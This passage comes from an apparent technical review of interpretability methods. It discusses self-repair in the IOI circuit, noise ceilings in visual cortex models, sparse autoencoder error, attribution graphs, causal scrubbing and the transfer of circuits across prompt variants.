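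A second cause of self-repair is a part that was opposing the ablated head. If a head adds 1 to a logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7, their net contribution is 0.3. Ablating the head also stops the subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3 and the other 0.7 appears to have been repaired. Rushing and Nanda found that a few neurons in the last MLP layer often produced much of this effect, and that these neurons differed from prompt to prompt. In the IOI task, McDougall and colleagues attributed 39% of self-repair to the two negative name movers, which suppress names that earlier heads have predicted. They concluded that the backup name movers work by a different mechanism.

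Rushing and Nanda doubted that self-repair had any single explanation. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue for one in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*. In their account, the parts that seem to react to an ablation were already responding to the ablated part in the intact model. In each of the four models they studied, one or two neurons carried just over half of the model's verdict on whether a statement was true or false.

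They moved the activity of these neurons in steps, from its normal value to its value for a matching statement with the opposite answer, and measured what later parts contributed at each step. A backup that switches on only after a failure should contribute the same amount until the signal is weak enough, then suddenly contribute more. If a part counteracts the signal all along, its contribution should change in a straight line. Of 81 later parts, 68 followed a line, and 52 of those counteracted the signal. Lines fitted at three steps also predicted the contributions at steps in between fairly well, with an R² of 0.65 to 0.91 depending on the model.

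Ahmad and colleagues then applied the method to the IOI circuit. Seven of the ten heads that their intervention could reach followed the same pattern, and all seven worked against the signal. This fits Gong and colleagues' finding that the backups already contribute to the answer before any ablation, and contribute more as name movers are removed.

The evidence is too narrow to show what causes self-repair in general. The four larger models did only one task, which had a one-word answer, and Ahmad and colleagues chose most of the later parts because their weights favour or suppress words related to truth and falsity. A part that opposes another could also do useful work, such as preventing overconfidence, so calling it a backup may misdescribe its normal job.

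### Finding a backup before it is needed

If a backup has no effect in the intact model, scoring that model's parts one at a time cannot reveal it. Gong and colleagues prove this by constructing two parts with the same activity, the same gradient and the same lack of effect when ablated. One is irrelevant, but the other becomes important when a particular set of parts is removed. Any score based on those three measurements will be the same for both.

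Their remedy is to ablate every candidate twice, once in the intact model and once after removing the known parts, and rank the candidates by how much their effect grows. This takes two runs per candidate, so the number of runs grows in proportion to the number of candidates instead of doubling with each added candidate.

When the three name movers were removed, a documented backup ranked above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best score based on the intact model. The rate was only 40% when other sets of three heads, chosen to do similar damage, were removed instead, so general disruption doesn't explain the result. However, some of the agreement is built in, because Wang and colleagues had also found the backups by removing the name movers.

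Gong and colleagues then took the eight highest-ranked heads and ran two further checks:

| Heads added to the circuit | Gap between circuit and model when the name movers are removed | Difference from ablating the documented backups |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.47 | – |
| Documented backups and the rest of the IOI circuit | 0.30 | 0 |
| Eight whose effect grew most | 0.24 | 0.99 |
| Eight with the largest effect after removal | 0.18 | 1.71 |
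| Eight random heads | 0.50 | 1.24 |

The middle column is a form of subset test in which K is always the three name movers. The last column compares the logit difference after ablating the name movers and the chosen eight heads with the logit difference after ablating the name movers and the documented backups. The heads with the largest effect after removal did best in the middle column but worse than random heads in the last column. A circuit can evidently match the model's response to an ablation by including the wrong heads, especially when the researcher tests only one K.

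The method worked less well where nobody had already documented the backups. Its ranking agreed with a direct measure of repair in 11 of 12 tests covering four groups of heads, but the average correlation was only 0.12. The researcher also has to specify which parts to remove, so the method can find the backups of a known mechanism but may miss a separate mechanism that nobody has thought to look for.

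### Escaping without the Mauthner cell

Biologists had met the same difficulty in fish. A zebrafish larva has a pair of giant neurons called Mauthner cells, one on each side of its hindbrain. When something touches the fish, one of these cells fires and the fish bends sharply away. The cell is so large, and fires so reliably before a fast escape, that it became a standard example of a single neuron triggering a behaviour.

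Liu and Fetcho (1999) killed the Mauthner cell with a laser. The larvae still made fast escapes from a touch on the head, but their escapes from a touch on the tail were impaired. When Liu and Fetcho also killed the smaller, similarly shaped cells in the next two segments of the hindbrain, the fast escapes from touches on the head disappeared.

In recordings from intact fish, O'Malley, Kao and Fetcho (1996) had found that the Mauthner cell was active during escapes from touches on the head or the tail, while the smaller cells were active only when the touch was on the head. The smaller cells were therefore already taking part in the escapes that survived the loss of the Mauthner cell. Without these recordings, someone who had tested only touches on the head might have concluded that the Mauthner cell was unnecessary.

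Edelman and Gally (2001) call this degeneracy, meaning that structurally different parts can perform the same function. They distinguish it from redundancy, in which identical parts perform the same function. Their examples include the genetic code, where several triplets of DNA letters specify the same amino acid. Degenerate parts may be interchangeable in one situation and do different things in another, as the fish's neurons do.

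The two identical paths at the start of this section are redundant, but the IOI backups look degenerate. Wang and colleagues thought training was unlikely to produce perfectly redundant parts, and that parts were more likely to look redundant on a narrow task than on everything the model does. Rushing and Nanda found support for this in ordinary text, where the backup heads sometimes move names without ablation. Testing a wider range of inputs can therefore reveal some backups that seem inactive on one kind of sentence.

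### Does a dormant backup belong in the explanation?

Wang and colleagues' subset test requires a circuit to include its backups. Niels and Iván call this a design decision that one could argue for or against. McGrath and colleagues point out that self-repair protects the model against a kind of damage that never occurs in ordinary use. A backup with no effect in the intact model plays no part in how the model normally answers, so listing every part that could take over would make the explanation larger without making it a better account of what the model does.

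But researchers often use circuits to predict what will happen when they change a model. Someone who ablates the three name movers to stop GPT-2 small from completing these sentences will fail, and they couldn't predict this from an explanation that omits the backups. The backups also make ablation experiments harder to interpret, because a small drop in performance can mean either that the ablated part did little or that other parts made up for its loss.

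The backups in the IOI circuit supply 0.57 of the logit difference of 2.57 before anyone removes anything, so they belong in the explanation even if it covers only the intact model. A part that does nothing on the inputs in question can reasonably be left out, as long as the explanation doesn't cover what the model would do if its other parts failed.

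## How much activity and behaviour remains unexplained

Ablation tests can show that a list includes enough parts to produce a behaviour, but not that anyone can predict what each part does. To test that, researchers use an explanation to predict the activity inside a system, then measure how much of the real activity the prediction misses. Visual neuroscientists have done this for decades, and they have had to decide which prediction errors count when the system itself is noisy.

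### The standard model of V1

Primary visual cortex, or V1, is where signals from the eyes first reach the cortex. In 1962 David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel described two types of V1 cell in cats. A simple cell responds to a light or dark edge at a particular angle and place. A complex cell also responds most strongly to a particular angle, whether the bar is light or dark.

In the standard model, a simple cell multiplies the brightness of each point in its part of the image by a weight and adds up the results. The weights form parallel stripes that alternate between positive and negative, so an edge that lines up with the stripes gives a large total. The cell's firing rate is the square of this total if it is positive and zero if it is negative, because a firing rate cannot be negative. A complex cell uses two such sets of weights, with their stripes offset from each other, and adds the squares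 of the two totals.

If a light bar gives totals of 3 and 4 in the two filters, a simple cell with the first filter responds with 3² = 9, and the complex cell responds with 3² + 4² = 25. A dark bar in the same place gives −3 and −4, so the simple cell doesn't respond, but the complex cell still responds with 25. Later versions of the model also divide each cell's response by the activity of its neighbours, which explains why responses level off at high contrast.

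### Explained variance and the noise ceiling

A V1 cell's response varies from image to image, and the explained variance is the share of this variation that a model predicts. But the response also varies when the animal sees the same image again, and no model that knows only the image could predict that part. Physiologists therefore show some images several times and subtract the variance between repeats. Du, Núñez-Ochoa and colleagues (2025), in *A simplified minimodel of visual cortical neurons*, use these formulas:

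explainable variance = total variance − variance between repeats

share explained = 1 − (mean squared error − variance between repeats) / explainable variance

If the total variance is 10 and the variance between repeats is 6, only 4 is explainable. A model with a mean squared error of 7.2 then explains 28% of the total variance but 70% of the explainable variance. No model could explain more than 40% of the total variance, a limit called the noise ceiling.

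The word "noise" is misleading because it covers everything that changes between repeats, including how alert the animal is and what neighbouring cells are doing. In his 2004 slides *What is the other 85% of V1 doing?*, Olshausen cites an experiment in which the ongoing activity of the surrounding population could account for 80% of the variance in a V1 neuron's response. A model could therefore reach the noise ceiling without explaining most of what drives the cell.

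### Fifteen per cent understood

In 2005, Bruno Olshausen and David Field published an estimate of how much of V1 researchers understood. They multiplied two fractions, the first of which was the share of V1 neurons that physiologists had adequately studied. Electrode recordings tend to pick up cells that produce large electrical signals, cells that respond to the images on the screen and, above all, cells that fire often. Olshausen estimated that recordings miss 50–60% of neurons because of their low firing rates, and another 5–10% for each of the other two reasons. Allowing for overlap, he considered 40% a generous estimate of the share studied.

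The second fraction was the share of variance that models explained in those neurons' responses to natural scenes, about 30–40%. Multiplying the two fractions gives 12–16%, so roughly 85% of V1's function was not understood.

The multiplication assumes that we know nothing about the neurons nobody had sampled. If they behave like the sampled ones, the models explain 30–40% of their activity too, and only 60–70% is unexplained. Later evidence from mice favours the more pessimistic assumption. An Allen Institute survey, reported in Technology Networks' *Nine Out of Ten Visual Neurons Don't Work the Way We Thought*, found that textbook cells make up a very small fraction of the neurons in the mouse's visual cortex. Researchers already knew that less specific cells existed, but were surprised to find that they were the majority.

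Olshausen also co-wrote *Do We Know What the Early Visual System Does?* (Carandini, Demb and colleagues, 2005), a review in which modellers of the early visual system compared their results. It reports that standard models explain about 80% of the variance in the responses of some retinal cells, though this is for flickering laboratory stimuli. In V1, they explain about 35–40% of the explainable variance in responses to movies that imitate natural vision. In V4, an area further along the visual pathway, an early attempt explained about 10%.

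The reviewers disagreed about what the unexplained 60% in V1 meant. David Tolhurst pointed to simple cells in ferrets, whose responses to photographs showed no astonishing departures from the simplest version of the model. In his best case, the correlation between predicted and actual responses was 0.73, or about 53% of the variance explained. He saw no reason to expect a dramatic change in how physiologists understood these cells. Olshausen replied that, with moving natural scenes, the models missed some responses completely and predicted others that never happened, in addition to getting the size of responses wrong. This suggested that activity elsewhere in the network was shaping the cell's response.

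Neither side could show whether the unexplained variance came from undiscovered mechanisms or from known ones that modellers had left out for convenience. Settling this required testing a model with all the known mechanisms on natural movies, which nobody had yet done. The amount of variance a model leaves unexplained is not enough to identify the cause.

### Deep networks as models of V1

Since then, modellers have trained artificial neural networks to predict V1 responses. Cadena, Denfield and colleagues (2019), in *Deep convolutional models improve predictions of macaque V1 responses to natural images*, compared two such networks with two older models. One network learned directly from the recordings. The other had already learned to recognise objects in photographs, and only its final connections to the neurons were fitted to the recordings. Du and colleagues later improved on both with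 a two-layer network on the same recordings. They also made much larger recordings in mice.

| Animal | Model | Share of explainable variance |
|---|---|---|
| Macaque | One filter per cell | 16% |
| Macaque | Bank of simple-cell and complex-cell filters | 46% |
| Macaque | Network trained on the recordings | 50% |
| Macaque | Network trained to recognise objects | 52% |
| Macaque | Two-layer network | 56% |
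| Mouse | One simple-cell and complex-cell pair per cell | 21% |
| Mouse | Linear filtering with a simple output curve | 31% |
| Mouse | Four-layer network | 73% |

In macaques, a large collection of standard filters does nearly as well as the networks, so the textbook account was a better starting point than the 85% figure suggests. In mice, the networks more than double the score of the older models.

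These percentages apply only to neurons that passed a reliability test. Both groups excluded neurons for which the image accounted for less than 15% of the variance, which left 166 of 262 macaque neurons and 14,504 of 29,608 mouse neurons. If we repeat Olshausen and Field's multiplication with these fractions and the best scores, the results are about 35% for the macaques and 36% for the mice. Both are more than double their estimate for V1 but well below 50%. The comparison is rough because some of the excluded neurons may just have been recorded poorly.

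More recording time would probably raise the scores. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) fitted curves to published results and projected that, on test images similar to the training images, models would capture 80% of the explainable variance with about 3 hours of recordings in macaque V1, 8 hours in mouse V1 and 26 hours in macaque V4. But in its simulations, if the part of the model shared by all neurons was wrong, the score levelled off below 100% however much data the modeller added.

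A model can also predict a neuron's responses well without explaining them. Cadena and colleagues looked for what their networks had captured beyond the standard filters, but found only that it was unrelated to how simple or how sharply tuned a cell was. Cowley, Stan and colleagues (2026), in *Compact deep neural network models of the visual cortex*, write that the computations of the best predictive models remain "buried beneath millions of parameters", and they looked for smaller models that predict well. Du and colleagues also looked for smaller models, fitting a separate small network to each neuron. These networks matched the two-layer network's scores in both species with an average of 32 second-layer filters per mouse neuron and 7 per macaque neuron.

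Researchers can use a predictive model to find gaps in the verbal account. In *Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons*, Karantzas, Franke and colleagues (2026) trained networks on recordings from 453 macaque V1 neurons, then used them to predict each neuron's response to 1.2 million photographs, far more than a monkey could view in an experiment. Many neurons had both a feature that excites them and a second feature that pushes their firing below its resting rate. Describing these neurons only by the image that excites them most would miss half of their selectivity. To qualify for this analysis, a model's predictions needed a correlation of only 0.4 with the neuron's averaged response, equivalent to 16% of the variance, though 98% of the V1 neurons passed.

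### Sparse autoencoders

An artificial network produces the same activity every time it processes the same input, apart from tiny rounding differences. Its noise ceiling is therefore 100%, and any variance that an explanation misses is real activity rather than noise.

Interpretability researchers usually try to explain this activity in terms of features, such as "this text is in French" or "the next word is a name". One neuron often responds to several unrelated things, so they look for features that are spread across many neurons. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that searches for them. It takes the list of numbers at one point in a language model and turns it into a much longer list of feature strengths, nearly all of them zero. It then tries to rebuild the original list from those few active features:

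activity = sum of (feature strength × feature direction) + constant + error

Autoencoders are trained to reconstruct a model's activity with little error while keeping few features active. These aims conflict, because more active features give a better reconstruction but a longer explanation. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly et al., 2024) trained autoencoders on Claude 3 Sonnet. On average, fewer than 300 features were active per token, and they explained at least 65% of the variance in the model's activity. Even a high percentage would not prove that the model itself uses these features, since autoencoders can also reconstruct the activity of networks with random weights.

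### Loss recovered

Explained variance treats all activity as equally important, so researchers also check how much the error affects the model's predictions. They replace the real activity with the autoencoder's reconstruction and measure the model's loss, which here means how badly it predicts the next token. The usual score is:

loss recovered = (loss with ablation − loss with reconstruction) / (loss with ablation − original loss)

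As with faithfulness, the result depends on the baseline, and an ablation that raises the loss more gives the same autoencoder a higher score. Suppose a model has a loss of 2.0, which rises to 2.2 when the autoencoder's reconstruction replaces a layer's activity. If replacing that activity with zeros raises the loss to 12, the autoencoder has recovered 98% of the loss. If replacing it with the layer's average activity raises the loss to only 4, the autoencoder has recovered 90%.

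In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) showed that the zero baseline can make an autoencoder's reconstructions look better than they are. They trained an autoencoder with 16 million features on GPT-4, and by this measure it recovered 98.2% of the loss. But when they ran GPT-4 on the reconstructions, its loss rose to the level of a model trained with about 10% of GPT-4's computing power.

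### Patterns in the error

Much of the error is predictable, which makes it more worrying than a random scatter of small mistakes. In *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Riggs and Tegmark (2024) applied a linear formula to the original activity and could predict about half of the error itself and more than 90% of the variation in the error's size. Larger autoencoders also mostly did badly on the same pieces of text as smaller ones.

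Some of the predictable half may consist of ordinary features that a larger autoencoder would learn. The other half seems different, because it contained fewer features still to be learned and new autoencoders trained on it did worse. It also caused a proportionate share of the damage to the model's predictions.

Researchers disagree about how much damage the error does for its size. Gurnee (2024) replaced activity in GPT-2 small with autoencoder reconstructions, then with random points equally far from the original activity. The reconstructions changed the model's predictions about two to four and a half times as much as the random points did. But a random change mostly goes in directions that the model hardly uses, so this baseline is easy to exceed. Lee and Heimersheim (2024) used more realistic changes as the baseline, and the effect of the autoencoder error no longer looked unusually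 large. The error is therefore probably about as important to the model as other activity of the same size, which is still a good reason to count it as unexplained.

### Error nodes in attribution graphs

In 2025 Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic built these errors into their explanations. They trained a cross-layer transcoder, which resembles a sparse autoencoder but learns to reproduce the MLPs' outputs. Each of its features reads from the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. They then replaced the MLPs with the transcoder to get a replacement model. With the largest transcoder for an 18-layer test model, the replacement model's top prediction matched the original's about half the time.

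To explain a single prompt, researchers correct the replacement model by adding back whatever the transcoder got wrong at each layer and word position. They also hold the attention patterns at their values in the original model. These changes guarantee that the replacement model gives exactly the original output, so the match is not evidence that the explanation is right.

The result is an attribution graph, which shows how strongly each active feature influences the others and the output. For a prompt asking for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, the graph has one path from "Dallas" to "Austin" through features for Texas, and another that is more direct. The corrections appear as error nodes, which influence other nodes, but the graph doesn't show what produces them.

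Two scores measure how much of a graph depends on error nodes. The completeness score is the average share of each node's input that comes from features or words rather than error nodes, weighted by the node's influence on the output. The replacement score is the share of the total influence on the output that starts at the words of the prompt rather than at error nodes.

Consider a simple chain in which the words influence feature A, A influences feature B, and B influences the output. At each of these three steps, 20% of the input comes from an error node:

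| Source of the output | Share |
|---|---|
| Error node at the output | 20% |
| Error node at B | 0.8 × 20% = 16% |
| Error node at A | 0.8 × 0.8 × 20% = 12.8% |
| Words in the prompt | 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 51.2% |

The completeness score is 80% because every node gets 80% of its input from known sources. The replacement score is only 51% because the unexplained share compounds at each step. With ten steps, the replacement score would be 11%, so an explanation that covers most of the input to every node can still leave most of a long computation unexplained.

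Neither score covers the attention patterns, which the method treats as given. A graph can show that a head copied information from one word to another, but not why the head attended to the word it copied from. In the IOI circuit, the S-inhibition heads turn the name movers' attention away from "John". An attribution graph of that prompt could show "Mary" being copied to the end of the sentence and still omit the step that favoured "Mary" over "John", even with both scores at 100%. The companion paper, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, reports that the graphs gave the Anthropic researchers satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

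Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) filled part of this gap in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*. An attention head computes how much to attend from one position to another by multiplying information from the two positions. If we write the activity at each position as a sum of features, the product becomes a sum with one term for each pair of features, so researchers can see which pairs made the head attend. The product also includes the autoencoder error at each position, which leaves some of the attention unexplained.

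Other researchers have tried to eliminate the error nodes. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* builds circuits from the model's own MLP neurons, which leaves no reconstruction error because nothing is reconstructed. The paper found that circuits built from the neurons' activity were about 100 times smaller than circuits built from the MLP's output, where the neurons' contributions are already mixed together. With a better way of choosing neurons, they matched the autoencoder circuits. Earlier comparisons had used the MLP's output, which is largely why neuron circuits were thought to need to be far larger than circuits of learned features.

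The comparison allowed autoencoder circuits to include the error term, so a circuit can score well on faithfulness even though part of it is, by definition, unexplained. Circuits made of neurons have no error term, but someone still has to explain what each neuron does, and the method for choosing the neurons holds the attention patterns fixed.

### Partial accounts of two kinds of head

Scores for whole layers do not measure how well any one mechanism has been explained. Researchers have measured this for a few attention heads, including induction heads. If "Harry Potter" appeared earlier and "Harry" appears again, an induction head attends to "Potter" and raises its logit. In the usual account, a previous-token head has marked "Potter" as the word that follows "Harry", and the induction head attends to "Potter" because of that mark.

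Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues at Redwood Research (2022) tested this account with a method they called causal scrubbing. Any explanation implies that some inputs are interchangeable. For example, if a head uses only the previous word, replacing its output on one text with its output on another text that has the same previous word should not hurt performance. Causal scrubbing makes all the swaps that an explanation allows and measures how much of the model's performance remains.

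In a small two-layer model, the usual account of induction heads preserved only about 35% of the performance that the heads provide. It was right about the previous-token heads but left out most of what made the induction heads useful. A revised account preserved about 89%. It adds that the induction heads also receive information by other routes and use earlier appearances of the repeated word to decide how strongly to attend.

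The revised account scores higher but is less specific. It allows more information to reach the heads, so it permits fewer swaps. An account that allowed every part to use everything would permit no swaps and would score 100% without explaining anything. A causal scrubbing score therefore means little unless we also know how much the explanation rules out.

The copy-suppression head in GPT-2 small has a narrower explanation, which accounts for 76.9% of its effect. To get this figure, McDougall and colleagues kept the head's effect only where it attended to words that the model was already predicting, and kept only the part of its output that changed the logits of those same words. They replaced everything else with averages and compared the model's predictions with the originals:

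share explained = 1 − KL(only copy suppression kept) / KL(whole head averaged)

The 76.9% is stronger evidence than a similar causal scrubbing score for a vague hypothesis, because the filter removes nearly everything the head could do except the mechanism being tested. The remaining 23% could come from a second function or from milder forms of copy suppression that the filter also removed, such as lowering the logits of related words, and the score cannot distinguish between the two. Like other scores based on mean ablation, it also leaves out anything the head does equally on every input.

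### What a small residual can hide

A residual of 23% invites further work, while one of 0.4% looks like success. But variance is an average over inputs, so it gives little weight to anything rare. Suppose a feature adds 20 units to some measured activity when it is active, which happens on 1 input in 1,000, independently of everything else. Its contribution to the variance is:

0.001 × 0.999 × 20² ≈ 0.4

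An account can explain 99.6% of the variance in an activity and still entirely miss a rare feature that has a large effect when it appears. If the total variance is 100, the standard deviation is 10, and the missed feature can shift the activity by 20, or two standard deviations.

A sparse autoencoder can miss rare features, because learning one does little to reduce the average error in training. Templeton and colleagues found that Claude 3 Sonnet could name all the boroughs of London, but they could find features for only about 60% of them in an autoencoder with 34 million features. Features were more likely to be missing for concepts that seldom occurred in the training data. The model evidently has information about the other boroughs, either as features the autoencoder did not learn or in some other form.

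Even a large amount of unexplained activity may often have nothing to do with the behaviour in question. While a language model matches a verb to its subject, most of its activity probably concerns the topic, the style and other things that do not affect the verb. An explanation of verb agreement does not have to predict that activity. Researchers who study the primary visual cortex (V1) similarly set aside the variance that the image does not cause.

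Researchers can test that reply, though, by deleting the residual and checking whether the behaviour changes. Evidence from GPT-4 shows that deleting a seemingly small residual can greatly affect how well a model predicts ordinary text. For a narrower behaviour, deleting it may have no effect, in which case the residual is irrelevant to that behaviour on the inputs tested.

Even then, an average can hide rare failures, as it did for the IOI circuit, so researchers also need to check the inputs with the largest errors. In the example above, missing the feature gives a squared error of about 400 whenever the feature is active, which would stand out because the error is usually near zero.

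This works only if the feature is active somewhere in the sample. If a feature is active on one input in 1,000, a random sample of 1,000 inputs has a 37% chance of containing none of those inputs, and a sample of 5,000 has a 0.7% chance. If the feature is active only on a kind of input that the researcher never samples, a larger sample won't help.

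## Testing the explanation on new inputs

To find a mechanism that is active only on inputs they haven't sampled, researchers have to try other kinds of input. In a transfer test, they take a circuit found on one set of inputs and score it on another set without searching for a new circuit. The second set changes something that the first set held fixed, such as the wording or the number of names. A search for worst cases, such as the IOI sentences about kisses and necklaces, stays within the original task.

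A circuit's score applies only to the inputs used to calculate it, because most automated searches estimate how much each connection matters on each prompt, average the estimates over all the prompts, and keep the connections with the highest averages. A connection that matters slightly on every prompt can have the same average as one that matters greatly on a few. Researchers then usually measure the circuit's faithfulness on more prompts of the same kind and average those results too.

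### One circuit for two tasks

Rai, Geva and Yao, in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, tested what a search returns when the prompts need different mechanisms. They gave Llama 3.1 two tasks. One was addition, such as "10 + 50 =". The other was entity binding, in which the model reads that the medicine is in box D and the rose is in box C, then has to say what box D contains. They searched for a circuit on each task alone and on an equal mixture, always keeping 5% of the model's connections:

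| Prompts used in the search | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on entity binding |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

Neither single-task circuit explains the other task, and the addition circuit does worse on entity binding than an empty circuit. The mixed circuit is no larger than either, but it scores at least as well on each task as the circuit made for that task. Its connections suggest that the model doesn't use one mechanism for both tasks, since 55% of them also appear only in the entity-binding circuit, 15% only in the addition circuit, 28% in both and 2% in neither. Someone who saw only the mixed circuit's scores could easily conclude that the model uses a single mechanism.

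The mixture can be unequal. In GPT-2 small, a search on a set of 30% IOI prompts and 70% repeated sequences found a circuit 88% as faithful on IOI as one found on IOI alone. The result depends somewhat on the search method. With a cruder method, the mixed circuit for addition and entity binding scored 0.71 on addition but only 0.08 on entity binding, so the search had mostly found one of the two mechanisms.

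### Variants of the same task

Nobody would mix addition with boxes of medicine by accident. But researchers might well write a set of prompts for a single task without realising that the model handles some of them differently. Rai, Geva and Yao therefore wrote 32 variants of four tasks. In the IOI variants they changed the order of the names, added a third person, or replaced the names with "Person X" and "Person Y". In the entity-binding variants they changed the number of boxes, or which box the question was about. They found a circuit for each variant from 600 prompts and tested it on 200 prompts from each related variant, using this measure:

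shortfall = faithfulness of the variant's own circuit − faithfulness of the transferred circuit

A small shortfall could be due to chance in which 200 prompts were in the test. To set a threshold for each variant, they drew two random samples, with replacement, from its test prompts and scored its own circuit on both. They repeated this 2,000 times and used the 95th percentile of the differences between the two scores as the threshold. A transfer counted as a failure only if its shortfall exceeded the larger of the two variants' thresholds, which were typically around 0.06.

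For example, the GPT-2 small circuit found on ordinary names scored 0.56 on the "Person X" prompts, where their own circuit scored 0.83. In the other direction, the scores were 0.60 and 0.73. The threshold was 0.04, so the transfer failed both ways. These are the results for all 136 pairs of variants, across GPT-2 small, Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen2.5:

| Task | Transfers both ways | One way | Neither way |
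|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Entity binding | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Sequence completion | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 43 | 86 | 7 |

The seven pairs that fail to transfer in either direction are the best evidence here that a model uses different mechanisms for what people call one task. A one-way transfer is harder to interpret because one mechanism may include the other, as when a circuit for adding three numbers also works for two, or the two may only partly overlap. Entity binding supplies 101 of the 136 pairs, so the totals are weak evidence of how often circuits transfer in general. Gur-Arieh and colleagues (2025) provide separate evidence that entity binding involves multiple mechanisms. They found three that interact, where earlier work had identified a single circuit.

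The threshold accounts for chance variation in the choice of test prompts but not in the circuit search. When Rai, Geva and Yao ran the search on two separate halves of the same variant's prompts, the resulting circuits had an overlap of 0.58, where 1 means identical and two random circuits would score 0.026. Transferring circuits between such halves would be a good null control, because it would measure the shortfall when the task hasn't changed. Without this control, the narrowest failures are doubtful. One of the seven pairs counts as a failure with a shortfall of 0.059 against a threshold of 0.053. Other failures are much clearer, and the overlap was below 0.5 in all seven pairs.

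The rule can also be too lenient, because it rejects only scores that are too low. In Qwen2.5, the circuit found on prompts with eight boxes scored 1.98 on prompts with two boxes, while the circuit found on two-box prompts scored 1.11. This counts as a successful transfer, although the eight-box circuit favours the right answer almost twice as strongly as the model does, relative to the baseline. If a circuit should behave like the model, some of the 43 two-way transfers may not be successful.

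### Grouping prompts before the search

Rai, Geva and Yao propose to fix this by grouping the prompts before looking for circuits. For each prompt, they estimate how much every connection contributes to the answer and note which connections account for 99% of the total. They then use a standard clustering algorithm to group prompts with similar patterns, and run an ordinary circuit search on each group. The clustering uses no labels for the task or variant a prompt came from.

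This worked well on mixtures of different tasks. In GPT-2 small, it divided a mixture of IOI and sequence-completion prompts into seven groups, none of which contained prompts from both tasks. It also mostly separated the variants in the seven pairs that had failed to transfer in either direction, placing 87–100% of prompts in a group dominated by their own variant.

As a control, they split the prompts at random and searched for a circuit in each part. The circuits from the clustered groups clearly divided the variants between them for four of the seven pairs, and less clearly for a fifth. The random split produced a division for two pairs. For the other pairs, clustering was not consistently better than splitting at random. The method can therefore suggest where a large difference in mechanism might be, but researchers can't yet rely on it to find subtler ones. Any mistakes in the estimates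 of what each connection contributes can also affect its results.

### Two orders of names

Another approach is to trace a separate circuit for every prompt and see which are similar. Franco, Rohr and colleagues did this for IOI in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026). They start with a head that affects the answer and look at where it attends. They break the information the head uses into small signals, each written by one earlier part of the model, and remove the most important signals until the attention falls below a threshold. The removed signals become connections in the circuit, and the procedure continues from the heads that wrote them.

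In GPT-2 small, the circuits fell into two families, depending on whether Mary or John came first in the sentence. The 15 wordings made no clear difference. In Pythia-160M, a model of similar size, the circuits fell into many small families based on the wording. A single description of "the IOI circuit" therefore leaves out the differences due to name order in GPT-2 small and those due to wording in Pythia-160M.

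GPT-2 small uses the same name mover, head 9 in layer 9, for both families of prompts, but this head receives very different signals in each. When the right name comes second, as in "Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to", four earlier heads mark "Kelly" with a signal that an automated labeller described as the second item in a parallel pair. When the right name comes first, the head relies on more general cues about sentence structure. These labels are tentative, because a language model wrote and judged them, and only 63% of the signals in GPT-2 small passed a test of whether their labels were meaningful. But the difference fits Kissane and colleagues' finding that the heads pass on whether a name came before or after "and". *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (2024), a feature-based study, had also reported subtle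 differences between the two orders.

A transfer test can miss this sort of difference. In the tests by Rai, Geva and Yao, the GPT-2 small circuit found on John-first sentences scored 0.55 on Mary-first sentences, nearly as high as the 0.59 scored by the circuit found on Mary-first sentences. The reverse transfer failed, scoring 0.52 against 0.85 for the circuit found on John-first sentences. The test keeps or cuts connections, and the same connection can carry different signals in different sentences. A successful transfer is therefore evidence that the list of parts applies to the new inputs, but much weaker evidence that the description of what those parts do still applies.

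### Sentences the algorithm should fail

Conversely, a circuit's parts can transfer to new inputs when the description of them doesn't, as with the IOI sentences in which both names occur twice. GPT-2 small usually prefers the right name in these sentences, although the published algorithm would have no name left to output. Nainani and colleagues also tried sentences in which Mary occurs three times and John twice. The model's logit difference fell to 1.23, while the circuit's was 3.17, giving a faithfulness of about 259%.

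The excess again comes from the ablation. The published circuit includes routes from the second "John" to the heads that detect repetition, but no such routes from any other word. Ablating everything else therefore leaves those heads able to detect only the repetition of "John", which in effect marks it as the name to reject. In the intact model, one of the S-inhibition heads attends about equally to the repeated "Mary" and the repeated "John".

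Restoring ten connections from the second "Mary" lowered the circuit's logit difference from 2.72 to 1.62, compared with 2.12 for the model. For sentences with three Marys, adding 20 connections brought the circuit's logit difference to 0.97, compared with 1.23 for the model. When Nainani and colleagues repeated the original search on the new sentences, they found the same 26 heads, so the list of heads was more general than the algorithm meant to explain it.

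The researchers only partly worked out how the model chooses between two repeated names. One of the previous-token heads attends mainly to whichever name came first, and both the model and the enlarged circuit do better when that name is Mary. This procedure is rather different from discarding every repeated name, but nobody could have discovered it from the original sentences, because both procedures give the same answer on them.

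### Earlier warnings

Researchers knew before most of this work that an interpretation could depend on the dataset. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) examined which sentences most strongly activated neuron 221 in the last layer of BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. Among questions from Quora, the top sentences were about the meaning of songs. Among passages from Wikipedia, they described events and began with a date. Among sentences from novels, they described characters taking things out of pockets and briefcases.

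The same thing happened with other neurons. Annotators looked at the top ten sentences for 25 neurons and found an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron across four datasets. Within a single dataset, both annotators saw a pattern in 80% of the neurons' sets of top sentences. They also saw one in 82% of the sets for random directions (arbitrary combinations of neurons), but in only 14% of the sets of randomly chosen sentences.

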